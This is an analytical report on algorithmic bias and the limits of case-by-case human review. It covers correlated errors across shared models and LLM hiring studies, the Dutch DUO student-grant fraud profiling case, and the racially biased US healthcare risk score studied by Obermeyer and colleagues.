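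According to *Algorithmic Pluralism*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have argued that the resulting "systemic exclusion" is unfair to the people it affects, even if overall accuracy is high and even if those people do not belong to any recognisable social group. An applicant rejected because of one employer's pointless preference can try elsewhere, but if every employer buys the same preference in the same software, they will all reject that applicant.

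Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the effect outcome homogenisation and give a way to measure it. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share one would expect if the failures were unrelated:

H = share of people failed by all ÷ product of the separate failure rates

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies consider the same ten great candidates and each wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two, 20% of the candidates get no offer. If the companies' errors were independent, the expected share would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, so H, the observed share divided by the expected share, is 25. If each company rejects a different pair, every candidate gets an offer and H is zero. An auditor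 who visited one company at a time would find a 20% error rate in both situations.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components make outcomes more alike. Models trained on the same data failed the same individuals more consistently, and this effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. An audit that only compares groups could therefore miss much of it. Building on a shared general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to the task.

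Commercial products from competing companies also tend to fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues compared three systems on each of eleven datasets of text, speech or images. On one set of spoken commands, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Improvements to one product rarely helped with the cases that every system got wrong. When Amazon improved its classifier for the tone of written text, the new version corrected 303 answers, but at least one of the other two systems had been right on each of them. These were benchmark tasks rather than decisions about jobs or benefits, so the results don't measure how much harm the shared errors cause.

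Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. With the language models, about 20% received none. All the firms had the same job description, so some of the agreement must reflect applicants who were unsuited to it. But the models' deviations from ratings that Kim and colleagues assigned by hand were also strongly correlated. In multiple-choice tests, more accurate models had more errors in common.

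*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten language models from different providers. Each model chose between two fictional candidates, and the name and graduation year of one were varied to suggest a different race, sex or age. A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that candidate less than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3% after post-training, which turns them into usable assistants. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more closely about skills and experience. Shared bias explains the differences between groups. The main difference was by age, with 20.1% of older candidates excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

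The post-trained models were also better at matching candidates to jobs, so each firm might reasonably see its own model as an improvement. Bone and colleagues conclude that individual firms can hardly identify the shared bias, and they want regulators to measure how closely firms' biases correlate. They tested the models on short synthetic profiles rather than full résumés, and gave every model the same instructions, whereas real employers would vary theirs.

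Hedden and Raghavan dispute that a shared algorithm excludes more people. Suppose two firms with one vacancy each rank three candidates in the same order. The first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first had rejected. One person is left without a job, as when the firms rank candidates differently. With a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm can change who is left out but not how many. Hedden and Raghavan add that an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, which also makes the exclusion rates that Kim and colleagues report less significant. They think it is unclear whether a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole social group, because the answer depends on how biased the available algorithms are.

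This is a strong reply about hiring, where firms usually fill their vacancies, but it works less well when the number of favourable decisions isn't fixed. Suppose 10,000 creditworthy borrowers apply to the same three lenders, which can lend to everyone who passes their threshold. Each lender wrongly refuses 5% of these borrowers. About one borrower is refused by all three if the lenders' errors are independent, but 500 are if the lenders share a model and a threshold. Hedden and Raghavan accept this arithmetic for a fixed threshold, but object that applying it to hiring amounts to assuming more jobs. The number of loans, benefits or pretrial releases need not be fixed in this way.

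Toups and colleagues' method needs a table with a row for every person and a column for every decision-maker. Each organisation has only the column showing its own decisions. Behm had the row showing his own results, but the rejections didn't make sense until he found out that the firms used the same software.

### What a single file can show

If a model takes a person's income from the wrong record, the score will be wrong even if the model calculates it correctly. A caseworker who has the payslip can see the mistake, but nobody could work out from selection rates which applicant it affected. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studies this situation in child welfare, where staff had to make decisions after being shown erroneous scores. A person's file may also contain a fact that the model had no input for, such as a letter about a dying parent or an amputation that explains the answer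 "no foot problems".

A single file can also reveal the open use of a forbidden criterion. If a case note gives an applicant's nationality as the reason for refusal, a reviewer can raise the alarm without a sample of 2,350, but the lender's two-year rule would leave no such note.

Reviewers can also narrow a disparity they cannot see. In the table above, a caseworker who cleared 15 of the 20 flagged minority applicants would have equalized the refusal rates, and might have done so just by correcting factual errors that happened to be concentrated in that group. In a child-protection field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025) found that staff using an algorithm made decisions with smaller disparities than following the algorithm alone would have produced. Researchers established this by comparing totals, and the staff could not have known it from their own cases.

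If reviewers pool their notes, they can find repeated errors much sooner than a statistical test would detect a difference in rates. Suppose a software fault records the wrong tenancy type in 1% of the larger agency's files. A reviewer with 118 files would expect to see it about once, and three reviewers in ten would not see it at all. Anyone who saw it would probably correct the file and move on. Together the twenty reviewers would have about 24 examples in a month. They could compare them, notice that the same form produced them all, and ask a developer to check the form. This works only if they describe the error in similar terms and someone reads all the notes.

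Software can also give the reviewer of a single file more evidence. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses counterfactual tests, which check whether a decision would flip if the applicant's protected characteristic were different. It then measures how many of the harmed applicants a reviewer would find by reading a given share of the decisions, selected using these tests, and compares this with picking files at random or by group membership. A recruiter could use such a test to find rejected applications to review that would otherwise go unread. The result depends on what the test changes, though. If the lender altered only an applicant's recorded ethnicity and kept the 14 months at the current address, the refusal would stand and the reviewer would miss the proxy.

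### Whether a model is easier to test than a person

In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2020) argue that predictive models could make discrimination easier to find than it was when people decided alone. Detecting it in human decisions can be "enormously difficult". An algorithm's makers must be far more specific than human decision-makers usually are, which gives an investigator more to examine. They say this benefit depends on changes to law and regulation, and warn that algorithms as organisations now apply them can increase the risk of discrimination.

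At the invented benefit office, for example, the developers had to choose what the model predicts, and an investigator can ask why they chose past refusals. The investigator can also remove the postcode, run the same 1,000 applications again and count how many flags change. This test can't be done on a caseworker, who can't forget a file and decide it again without knowing the postcode.

Researchers can test human decision-makers from outside, but it takes a lot of work. They usually send employers matched fictional applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. One large American experiment, cited by Bone and colleagues, found that employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants, with wide variation between firms. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 21% of the firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias. A reviewer could therefore learn little about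 any one employer from a market average.

Wachter and colleagues seem to disagree, since they describe automated discrimination as subtle and hard to detect, but they are mainly concerned with the people it affects. A prejudiced official may alert the applicant with a remark, while a model gives no such signal, and many people never learn that a model was involved. Both arguments can be right, because the applicant and the reviewer have less to notice, while an investigator with the model and its data can test much more. Discrimination law that relies on victims' complaints will then miss cases that an investigator could have found.

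So the advantage depends on whether anyone can investigate. The office must keep the inputs and scores for all 1,000 applications, including those it paid at once. It also needs to know each applicant's group; DWP's test for ethnicity failed because it lacked this information. Someone outside the office needs a right to see the data and the model. Wachter and colleagues also want a standard measure, so that a designer can't choose whichever fairness statistic looks best. Private lawsuits won't always provide this scrutiny. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* notes that American employers' demands for arbitration make it hard for workers to bring a claim as a group, and that opaque algorithms take more resources to examine.

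Hedden and Raghavan see a further advantage when many firms share an algorithm, because an investigator can connect hiring outcomes to one ranking instead of having to separate the effects of many. This helps only if the investigator can see the ranking, and any fault in the shared algorithm affects every firm that uses it until someone finds it.

Testing the model also does not test the human part of the decision process. Suppose the benefit office's caseworker starts refusing 60% of flagged minority applicants and 50% of flagged majority applicants. Rerunning the model would not reveal this difference. By the formula used for the larger agency, an analyst would need about 860 reviewed files to detect it reliably, and at 60 files a month, collecting them would take more than fourteen months.

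## Dutch student-grant checks: staff selecting from a ranked list

Dutch student grants were Bovens and Zouridis's main example of discretion passing to system designers, because software awarded the money. People decided much more in the fraud checks on one of these grants. From 2012 to 2023 the Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays student finance in the Netherlands, looked for students who claimed to live away from home but lived with their parents. A formula ranked the students by risk, DUO staff worked down the list choosing whom to investigate, and inspectors visited those students at home. Auditors later found that staff had selected students with a non-European migration background far more often than students of Dutch origin. There was already a gap between the two groups in the formula's scores, and the manual selection widened it.

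A student living away from home could receive about €2,000 a year more than one living with their parents. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation commissioned by the education ministry, traces the checks to press reports of abuse in 2009. Parliament supported stricter enforcement, and a change in the law made it easier. Before 2012, DUO had to prove that a student lived with their parents. After that, it only had to find that the student did not live at their registered address.

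### From score to home visit

The score ran from 0 to 180. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ ranged from 5 to 120 points, with more points for younger students and for those living closer to their parents. R₃ added at most 30 points for some older students, depending on the ages in official records and how long the students had lived away from home. A score of 60 or more meant high risk.

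A 17-year-old at the lowest vocational levels who lived 1.5 kilometres from their parents scored 1.2 × 95 = 114. A university student of the same age at the same distance scored 0.8 × 95 = 76. A 19-year-old university student who had moved 60 kilometres away scored 0.8 × 20 = 16. Nobody who lived more than 20 kilometres from their parents could reach 60. If DUO did not know where the parents lived, the student scored zero and went into a separate class, "unknown risk".

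This formula was a set of rules rather than a statistical model, because nobody had fitted it to data, but DUO used its scores as it would have used a model's. Officials from several agencies devised the risk profile at a workshop and built it from records that DUO already held. In 2010 investigators tried it out by visiting about 80 addresses. PwC found no risk analysis behind the profile and no formal validation by an expert. The designers had relied partly on whether the results seemed logical to them.

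The criteria were not properly tested until more than ten years later, when DUO asked Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, to compare them with the results of random checks from 2014 and 2017. The education minister reported the outcome to parliament in the Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024). Age and level of education did not predict misuse well enough to be useful. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only for students in higher education. Vocational students had received extra points for their type of education for twelve years, and the minister also told the lower house in 2024 that this criterion had not been justified.

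An employee in DUO's enforcement department downloaded the list for a region where the agency had hired inspectors, sorted it by score and started at the top. The employee looked up details about each student, such as housemates, the size of the home and any internship address. Work instructions listed reasons not to visit, including having a child or living in a student house, with a partner or in a care institution. They also listed reasons to visit, such as many residents in a small home, registration at a relative's address, or an address close to the parents. One of these was enough to justify visiting a high-scoring student. Registration at a relative's address therefore counted as suspicious, although students who lived with relatives were entitled to the grant.

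PwC describes the instructions as a bare list of criteria that did not explain how to weigh the facts in a file. Staff could choose what else to look up, and they discussed difficult cases with colleagues when they felt the need. Nobody routinely checked the selections, and PwC could not reproduce them.

External inspectors made the visits. At first some worked for municipalities, but from 2017 all came from private firms. Students could refuse to cooperate. The inspector described the rooms and the student's belongings, then gave DUO an opinion. A DUO employee read the report and decided whether the student lived there. If the employee decided the student did not, DUO reduced the grant, reclaimed the difference and could impose a fine, which for a first offence was up to half the amount wrongly paid. The student could object in writing and then go to court.

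### How the gap grew

DUO did not record students' ethnicity or migration background in this process. In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, matched DUO's records with its own data on where students and their parents were born. It released only group totals, which Algorithm Audit analysed. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) counts students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. The main analysis covers all 248,650 students who received the grant on 1 February 2014. A second analysis covers 2019, when most recipients were vocational students because the government had abolished the grant for new higher-education students in 2015.

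The table shows how many times as likely each outcome was for students with a non-European migration background as for students of Dutch origin.

| Outcome | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula classed the student as high risk | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Staff selected the student for a check | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Staff selected the student, among those at high risk | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Staff selected the student, among those at low risk | 1.8 | 4.2 |
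| Staff selected the student, among those at unknown risk | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The first ratio for 2014 comes from the formula alone. Two of its three criteria, education level and distance from parents, were proxies for a non-European background. Students with that background made up 63.3% of students at the lowest vocational levels but 13.2% of university students. They also made up over 40% of students living within a kilometre of their parents, compared with 11.1% of those more than 50 kilometres away. They tended to be older, and the formula gave older students fewer points, but this did not fully offset the effect of the other two criteria.

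The ratio of 6.2 combines the effects of the formula and the manual selection. Staff selected about 3% of the students with a non-European background and about 0.5% of those of Dutch origin. If staff had selected students of every origin at the same rate within each risk class, the overall ratio would have been about 1.7, based on the audit's counts. That disparity would have come from the formula, and DUO's selection process made it several times larger.

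The 2019 figures also suggest that the disparity arose in the manual step. That year the formula was slightly less likely to class students with a non-European background as high risk. Many of them were migrants whose parents' address DUO did not know, so they scored zero. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often.

Staff working from the top of the list may explain part of the gap within the high-risk class, as the minister suggested. Students with a non-European background made up 43.5% of the "very high" category in 2014, compared with 31.2% of the "high" category. But they made up 73.9% of the high-risk students staff selected, so the order of the list is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

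PwC had already found the main problem at the same step, using much cruder data. It could not get figures on individual students' backgrounds in time, so it compared neighbourhoods where at least 40% of residents had a migration background with all others. It then applied the four-fifths rule to each stage. The manual selection failed in every year PwC examined, while the formula failed in only some. PwC also used the random checks to look at students who had come up for manual review but were not misusing the grant. Staff had selected 86% of those in high-migration neighbourhoods for a visit and 63% of those elsewhere.

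### Instructions, freedom and prejudice

Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice among individual officials caused the disparity. This is only weak evidence that prejudice played no part, because the investigation did not cover how the disparity arose in manual selection. Algorithm Audit suggested that the work instructions could be a source, particularly the exclusion of student houses.

Residents of Dutch student houses often interview applicants for a vacant room and choose their new housemate. PwC cites research suggesting that this can lead to discrimination, and that students without a migration background are heavily over-represented in such houses. If staff skip everyone registered at a student house, each decision is sensible because the student probably does live there, but together these decisions mostly remove students of Dutch origin from the list.

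This exclusion probably does not explain the whole gap. For it alone to produce the ratio of 5.5 among high-risk students, it would have had to remove about 82% of those of Dutch origin and none of those with a non-European background. Staff's reasons for visiting could have added to the gap. PwC notes that adult children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live much closer to their parents on average. This shorter distance had already raised these students' scores, and staff then used it again as a reason for a visit.

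The MP Beckerman (2024), in *Motie van het lid Beckerman c.s*, offered another explanation, which was that staff had to choose for themselves whom to select and this left room for prejudice. PwC's findings about missing quality control support the claim that there was room, but they do not show how staff used it. In June 2024 the minister reminded the Tweede Kamer that "bias" in these reports was a statistical term and did not imply that staff had deliberately selected certain groups.

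Staff could see an individual student's address, housemates and living space, but not the overall pattern of selections. According to PwC, they did not know how well the process performed or what the random checks had shown about it. DUO's yearly reports to the ministry, which it produced until 2017, mainly covered costs, money recovered and the share of checked students whose grants it had reduced.

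### More checks, more findings

In 2014, inspectors visited 2,810 students, and DUO concluded that 1,240 of them were misusing the grant. Students with a non-European background made up 86.3% of those 1,240. Someone who saw only this figure might conclude that most misuse was by migrants and their children.

Algorithm Audit attributes the figure largely to what it calls a magnifying-glass effect. DUO could find misuse only among the students it checked. Suppose misuse was equally common among students of every origin and visits detected it equally well. A group that received 63% of the visits would then account for about 63% of the findings, even if it made up only 22% of grant recipients.

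The same reasoning does not explain why students with a non-European background accounted for 63% of visits but 86% of findings of misuse. By the audit's counts, about 60% of visits to these students ended in such a finding, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. In 2019 the figures were about 51% and 32%. Misuse may have been more common among the selected students from this group, staff may have had stronger evidence against them, or inspectors and officials may have more readily concluded that these students were not living at their registered address.

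The audit could not separate these explanations because it could not investigate whether the visits were biased, and the random samples were too small to compare true rates of misuse. PwC's analysis of the samples does suggest that the formula was poor at identifying misuse. It missed about nine in ten of the students who misused the grant in high-migration neighbourhoods and about five in ten elsewhere. People in high-migration neighbourhoods could therefore face more unnecessary visits while most of the misuse there went undetected.

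Gaebler and Goel's test would not settle the matter either. It would not indicate discrimination, because DUO picked this group more often and with more success, but that result is reassuring only if the findings are reliable. The Ministerie van OCW's *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Soepboer (NSC)*, a memo written for the minister after the addendum appeared, acknowledged that the distortion looked stronger than PwC's work had suggested and seemed to extend to the home visits.

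The unnecessary visits are easier to interpret. In 1,570 visits in 2014, inspectors found that the student was using the grant lawfully. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to receive such a visit. In each of these visits, an inspector came to the door and asked to look through the student's room, and the student had no finding to object to afterwards.

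Over-checking can also sustain itself. PwC warned that DUO's manual selection carried a risk of self-confirmation. An employee who mostly sends inspectors to students with a migration background will mostly read about misuse by such students, so staff and managers could draw the wrong conclusion from their own results. This could happen even though there was no automatic feedback loop, since DUO's formula was not retrained on new findings and its criteria stayed the same throughout. Some interviewees told PwC that DUO had kept searching in the minority population because they thought it had a useful deterrent effect.

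Over the whole period, 69% of the students selected for further investigation turned out not to have misused the grant, and this share stayed fairly constant. These results could have prompted doubts, but DUO continued to select students in the same way.

### The pattern in the objections

According to Algorithm Audit, students with a non-European background made up 85.2% of those who objected to a finding in 2014, 79.3% in 2019, 80.0% in 2021 and 82.6% in 2022. DUO upheld objections equally often regardless of the student's origin, so Algorithm Audit found no bias in the objection procedure itself.

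An objections officer could therefore treat every file fairly and still work with a very skewed set. The 2014 share is close to this group's 86.3% share of the findings, which suggests that these students were not unusually inclined to object. The earlier steps had largely determined who could object.

This gap was large enough to show in a single officer's caseload, unlike the gap in the earlier example of twenty reviewers. In 2014, an officer with ten objections would on average have had eight or nine from students with a non-European background. If objections had come from grant recipients at random, eight or more of the ten would have come from such students only about once in 6,000 times. The files did not state the students' origins, but names and family details would often have suggested them. To recognise the pattern, though, the officer would have had to consider the files as a group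 and know roughly what share of all grant recipients had a non-European background.

The procedure did not encourage this. An objection concerned whether the student lived at the address, so the officer did not need to ask why DUO had selected that student. DUO handled objections on paper without digitising them, so anyone looking for patterns had to search the files by hand. DUO did so in 2023 and found only two cases in eleven years that raised profiling or the method of selection.

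Courts corrected faults that appeared in individual cases. In 2016 the country's highest court for social security cases ruled that DUO could not use unauthorised inspectors, which led to successful objections and appeals. After another case, in 2017, the company behind the national public transport card stopped giving DUO travel data. These rulings changed how DUO collected evidence about students it had already selected, but did not change the ranking or the manual selection.

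### Who noticed, and when

PwC searched about 3,500 documents and found that some people had noticed parts of the unequal treatment before the checks began, although Holstege and colleagues write that it went unnoticed for over ten years.

In February 2010 the steering group for the plan against misuse knew that the draft criteria mainly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. It did not investigate further or change the profile. According to a handover document from that June, misuse appeared to be more common among minority groups, such as students of Moroccan descent. The next version, from later the same month, left this out, and the ministry's progress reports to parliament did not mention it either.

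The second warning came in 2013, when the minutes of DUO's inspection team recorded "a certain prejudice" in the external inspectors' reports that was carrying over into the rest of the process. The minutes also recorded complaints that the checks were too strict. DUO later made its enforcement policy more lenient, but did not examine whom it was selecting for checks.

In early 2022, after the Dutch government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority, the education minister asked DUO whether it used algorithms to select people. The minister made clear that the question was about more than nationality. In June, DUO answered that it saw no sign of criteria derived from nationality in these checks. It added that it could hardly judge its own unconscious bias and that a third party should investigate. PwC found no evidence that anyone investigated at the time.

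Journalists looked at the cases as a group. In the summer of 2022 a higher-education news agency won a grant to investigate possible racism in the checks, and in April 2023 reporters asked DUO for documents on how it selected suspects. That June the investigative platform Investico and the public broadcaster's programme NOS op 3 reported that students with a migration background were strikingly over-represented among those DUO accused. They had no official data on students' origins, and Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that the early evidence relied on surnames and estimates. Algorithm Audit's figures on objections later broadly confirmed the journalists' findings.

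DUO stopped using the risk profile in June 2023, soon after the story became public, and began to select students only at random. The Dutch data protection authority opened an investigation in July, and the ministry commissioned the PwC investigation. On 1 March 2024 the minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, and the head of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. According to the minister's letter, about 26,800 students had received a home visit since 2012, and roughly a third of the visits had led to a finding of misuse.

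Three weeks after the apology, Beckerman asked in a Tweede Kamer debate why it covered the process and the over-representation but not the people whom DUO had wrongly accused (*Fraudebestrijding door DUO*, 2024). PwC had not examined individual files, so its report could not identify those people. After the figures from Statistics Netherlands appeared in May, the government announced a €61 million compensation plan.

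In November 2024, Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* called for strict regulation of all such profiling. The chair of the data protection authority also warned that year that discriminatory rule-based algorithms were "around every corner" in Dutch executive agencies. The minister nevertheless regarded random checks as temporary. They give every student the same chance of a visit, but they find less misuse than a good risk profile would and send inspectors to more students who have done nothing wrong. The letter promised a new risk-based approach, with validation and regular evaluation. In the meantime, because the results of random checks do not depend on whom staff suspect, DUO could finally measure how misuse differs between groups if the sample is large enough.

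### Searching for disparities without ethnicity data

Getting reliable figures on students' origins took almost a year from the first news reports, and many organisations could never obtain such figures. European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. Algorithm Audit therefore tried out a method for detecting unequally treated groups without specifying beforehand which groups to compare. Holstege and colleagues developed it further and published a conference paper on it in 2026.

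The method starts with all students in one cluster and a measure of how the process treated them, in this case whether the formula classed them as high risk. An algorithm splits the cluster into two groups, each made up of students with similar characteristics. It keeps the split if both groups are large enough and at least one has a rate of high-risk classification no lower than the original cluster's. It then tries to split the cluster in which the classification varies most, and continues until it can make no more acceptable splits.

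An algorithm that searches for differences will usually find some by chance. The researchers therefore formed the clusters using 80% of the data and tested the differences on the remaining 20%. They also used a stricter significance threshold because they were testing several clusters at once.

For 2014 they excluded students at unknown risk and analysed the other 214,599. The method produced three clusters:

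| Cluster | Students | Classed as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The method did not use the last column to form the clusters. The researchers estimated it afterwards from the national statistics to see whether the method had found a group that the formula was known to disadvantage. A repeat with the 2019 data gave two clusters, one with 17% of students at high risk and an estimated non-European share of 14%, and the other with 46% at high risk and an estimated share of 36%.

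This was a fairly easy test. The researchers gave the method the same three characteristics that the formula used, so it was likely to find that vocational students living near their parents had high scores, which anyone could have worked out from the points table. Recognising that this cluster contained many students with a migration background was harder, and still required outside data or knowledge of Dutch society. The method may find nothing if a process relies on a proxy that is missing from the data. Holstege and colleagues present the clusters as a starting point for human experts, since a difference in treatment does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination.

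They also applied the method only to the formula's output, although most of the disparity arose when staff chose from the list. The addendum suggests that an auditor could instead use selection for a check as the measure. Tracing the effect of the instructions would also require data on what staff looked at, such as whether a student lived in a student house or with a relative. DUO would have needed to record those details and the reason for each decision in a form that someone could count.

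## A US care programme: doctors deciding only between two thresholds

DUO's staff could pick any student on their ranked list, but doctors in an American hospital system that used a commercial risk score in the 2010s were asked only about patients in a middle band of scores. Software identified patients above that band for extra care, and nobody put forward patients below it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the scores with medical records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

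The score helped select patients for a "high-risk care management" programme, which gave people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Such programmes are expensive, so health systems try to reserve them for patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper names neither the hospital nor the product, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified the maker as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth.

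### Three bands of patients

The health system ranked its patients by score in each enrolment period. A patient at the 97th percentile scored higher than about 97% of the others.

| Score | What happened next | Out of 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 97th percentile and above | Software identified the patient for the programme | 30 |
| 55th to 96th percentile | The patient's doctor received background data and considered whether the programme would help | 420 |
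| Below the 55th percentile | Nobody put the patient forward | 550 |

A doctor's knowledge of a patient could therefore affect the decision only if the patient's score was high enough. The 550 patients in the lowest band received no extra care, and their doctors received no prompt to consider them for it.

Automatic identification did not guarantee a place. Only 1.3% of patient-years (one patient in one calendar year) ended in enrolment, less than half the share in the top band. Enrolment also depended on how doctors responded and on administrative conditions, such as which practice the patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home.

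### How equal scores hid unequal illness

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The model used a year of each patient's insurance data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict how much their care would cost in the following year. It did not use race. The health system treated the predicted cost as a measure of need.

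Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients generated an average of $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer operations in hospital and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers assigned them to a Black doctor.

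Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. The first sees specialists regularly, and the care costs $9,000 a year. The second can rarely get time off work for appointments, and the care costs $7,200. If nothing changes for either patient, a model that correctly predicts next year's bills will give the second a lower score, and the second would have to become sicker to reach the first patient's score.

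At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. According to earlier research that the paper cites, the gap in blood sugar control implies a 30% difference in mortality.

To estimate the effect on the top band, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the band from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps never brought in sicker White patients from below the threshold, so 46.5% measures the disparity and does not forecast whom a score that predicted illness would select.

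Two common checks would have missed the problem. One compares predictions with what later happened, and the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The other check compares selection rates. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of patient-years but 17.7% of the top band, a disparate impact ratio of about 1.6 in their favour, so the four-fifths rule would have shown no disadvantage to them. Using group totals, the researchers could see the problem only when they compared the scores with illness.

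### How far doctors corrected the score

Obermeyer and colleagues then examined whether doctors had made up for the bias. They compared the patients who joined the programme with four simulated groups of the same size. For two of these, they kept the real number of enrolments at each percentile of the score and changed only which patients were enrolled. For the other two, they ignored the original score and used their own models.

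| How patients were chosen | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

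The random draw represents doctors who consider only a patient's score, not race or anything else. The Black share of actual enrolments was 0.9 percentage points higher, or about 12 more Black patients among roughly 1,300 enrolments. The paper describes this as redressing a small part of the bias, but it reports a P value of 0.83, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The third row shows that a much larger correction was possible. With the same number of places at each score, choosing the patients with the most predicted illness would have added about 100 Black patients. But the simulation could rank everyone in the health system who had a similar score, while a doctor knew only the patients of one practice.

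The last column suggests that the people who enrolled were no sicker than a random draw from patients with similar scores. Doctors may still have chosen well, because a count of illnesses leaves out much of what they consider. *Clinician Considerations When Selecting High-Risk Patients for Care Management* (2015) describes a similar programme at Partners HealthCare, a Massachusetts hospital group that used Optum's software. Researchers interviewed 20 pairs of doctors and nurse care managers. All the pairs considered patients' home and social circumstances, and 85% considered whether patients could follow medical instructions and find their way around the health system. Insurance claims contain little information about these factors.

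Doctors at another hospital system could change the score itself. Crane-Droesch, Hanish and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Acumen or Biased Clinicians?*, studied Medicare patients at the University of Pennsylvania's primary care practices. Doctors were 1.4 percentage points less likely to review a Black patient's score than a White patient's, but when they did review scores, they raised them slightly more for Black patients. Black patients were 0.5 percentage points more likely to enter the care programme. The comparison uses the score as a stand-in for health, so if this score also understated Black patients' illness, that advantage could be too small to make up for it.

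### What a doctor could know about the score

A doctor who knew a patient well might notice that the patient was sicker than the score suggested, and could recommend the programme for that reason. But the doctor could discover that the score meant something different for Black patients only by comparing how sick Black and White patients with the same score were on average, across many patients.

This would have been difficult at Partners, where each doctor reviewed between 1 and 39 patients in 2013. Suppose a doctor has 39 patients with similar scores, five of them Black, and that in the wider population Black patients with those scores have one more chronic condition on average than White patients. If the number of conditions varies between patients with a standard deviation of two, about one in seven such doctors would find that their own Black patients had fewer conditions on average than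 their White patients. Real lists would also mix high and low scores, which would hide the gap further.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect too little past treatment. Training could have taught them this in general terms, but they would still not have known how much to adjust for it.

Doctors also could not see each other's decisions. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (2016), a follow-up at Partners, examined 35 practices that reviewed lists from the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, practices judged between 36% and 99% of their listed patients to be high-risk, and referred between 18% and 96% of their listed patients to the programme. Differences in local services may explain some of this variation. The study recommended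 continual training and feedback to protect against unintentional bias, because practices made these decisions patient by patient.

### Choosing a different target

The manufacturer made the choice with the largest effect before any doctor saw a score, when it decided to predict cost. This was defensible, since the programme aimed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost data are easy to obtain and need no cleaning, which makes cost a clear example of a target of convenience.

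Obermeyer and colleagues tested other targets by training three models in the same way on the same patients, again without using race. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
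|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

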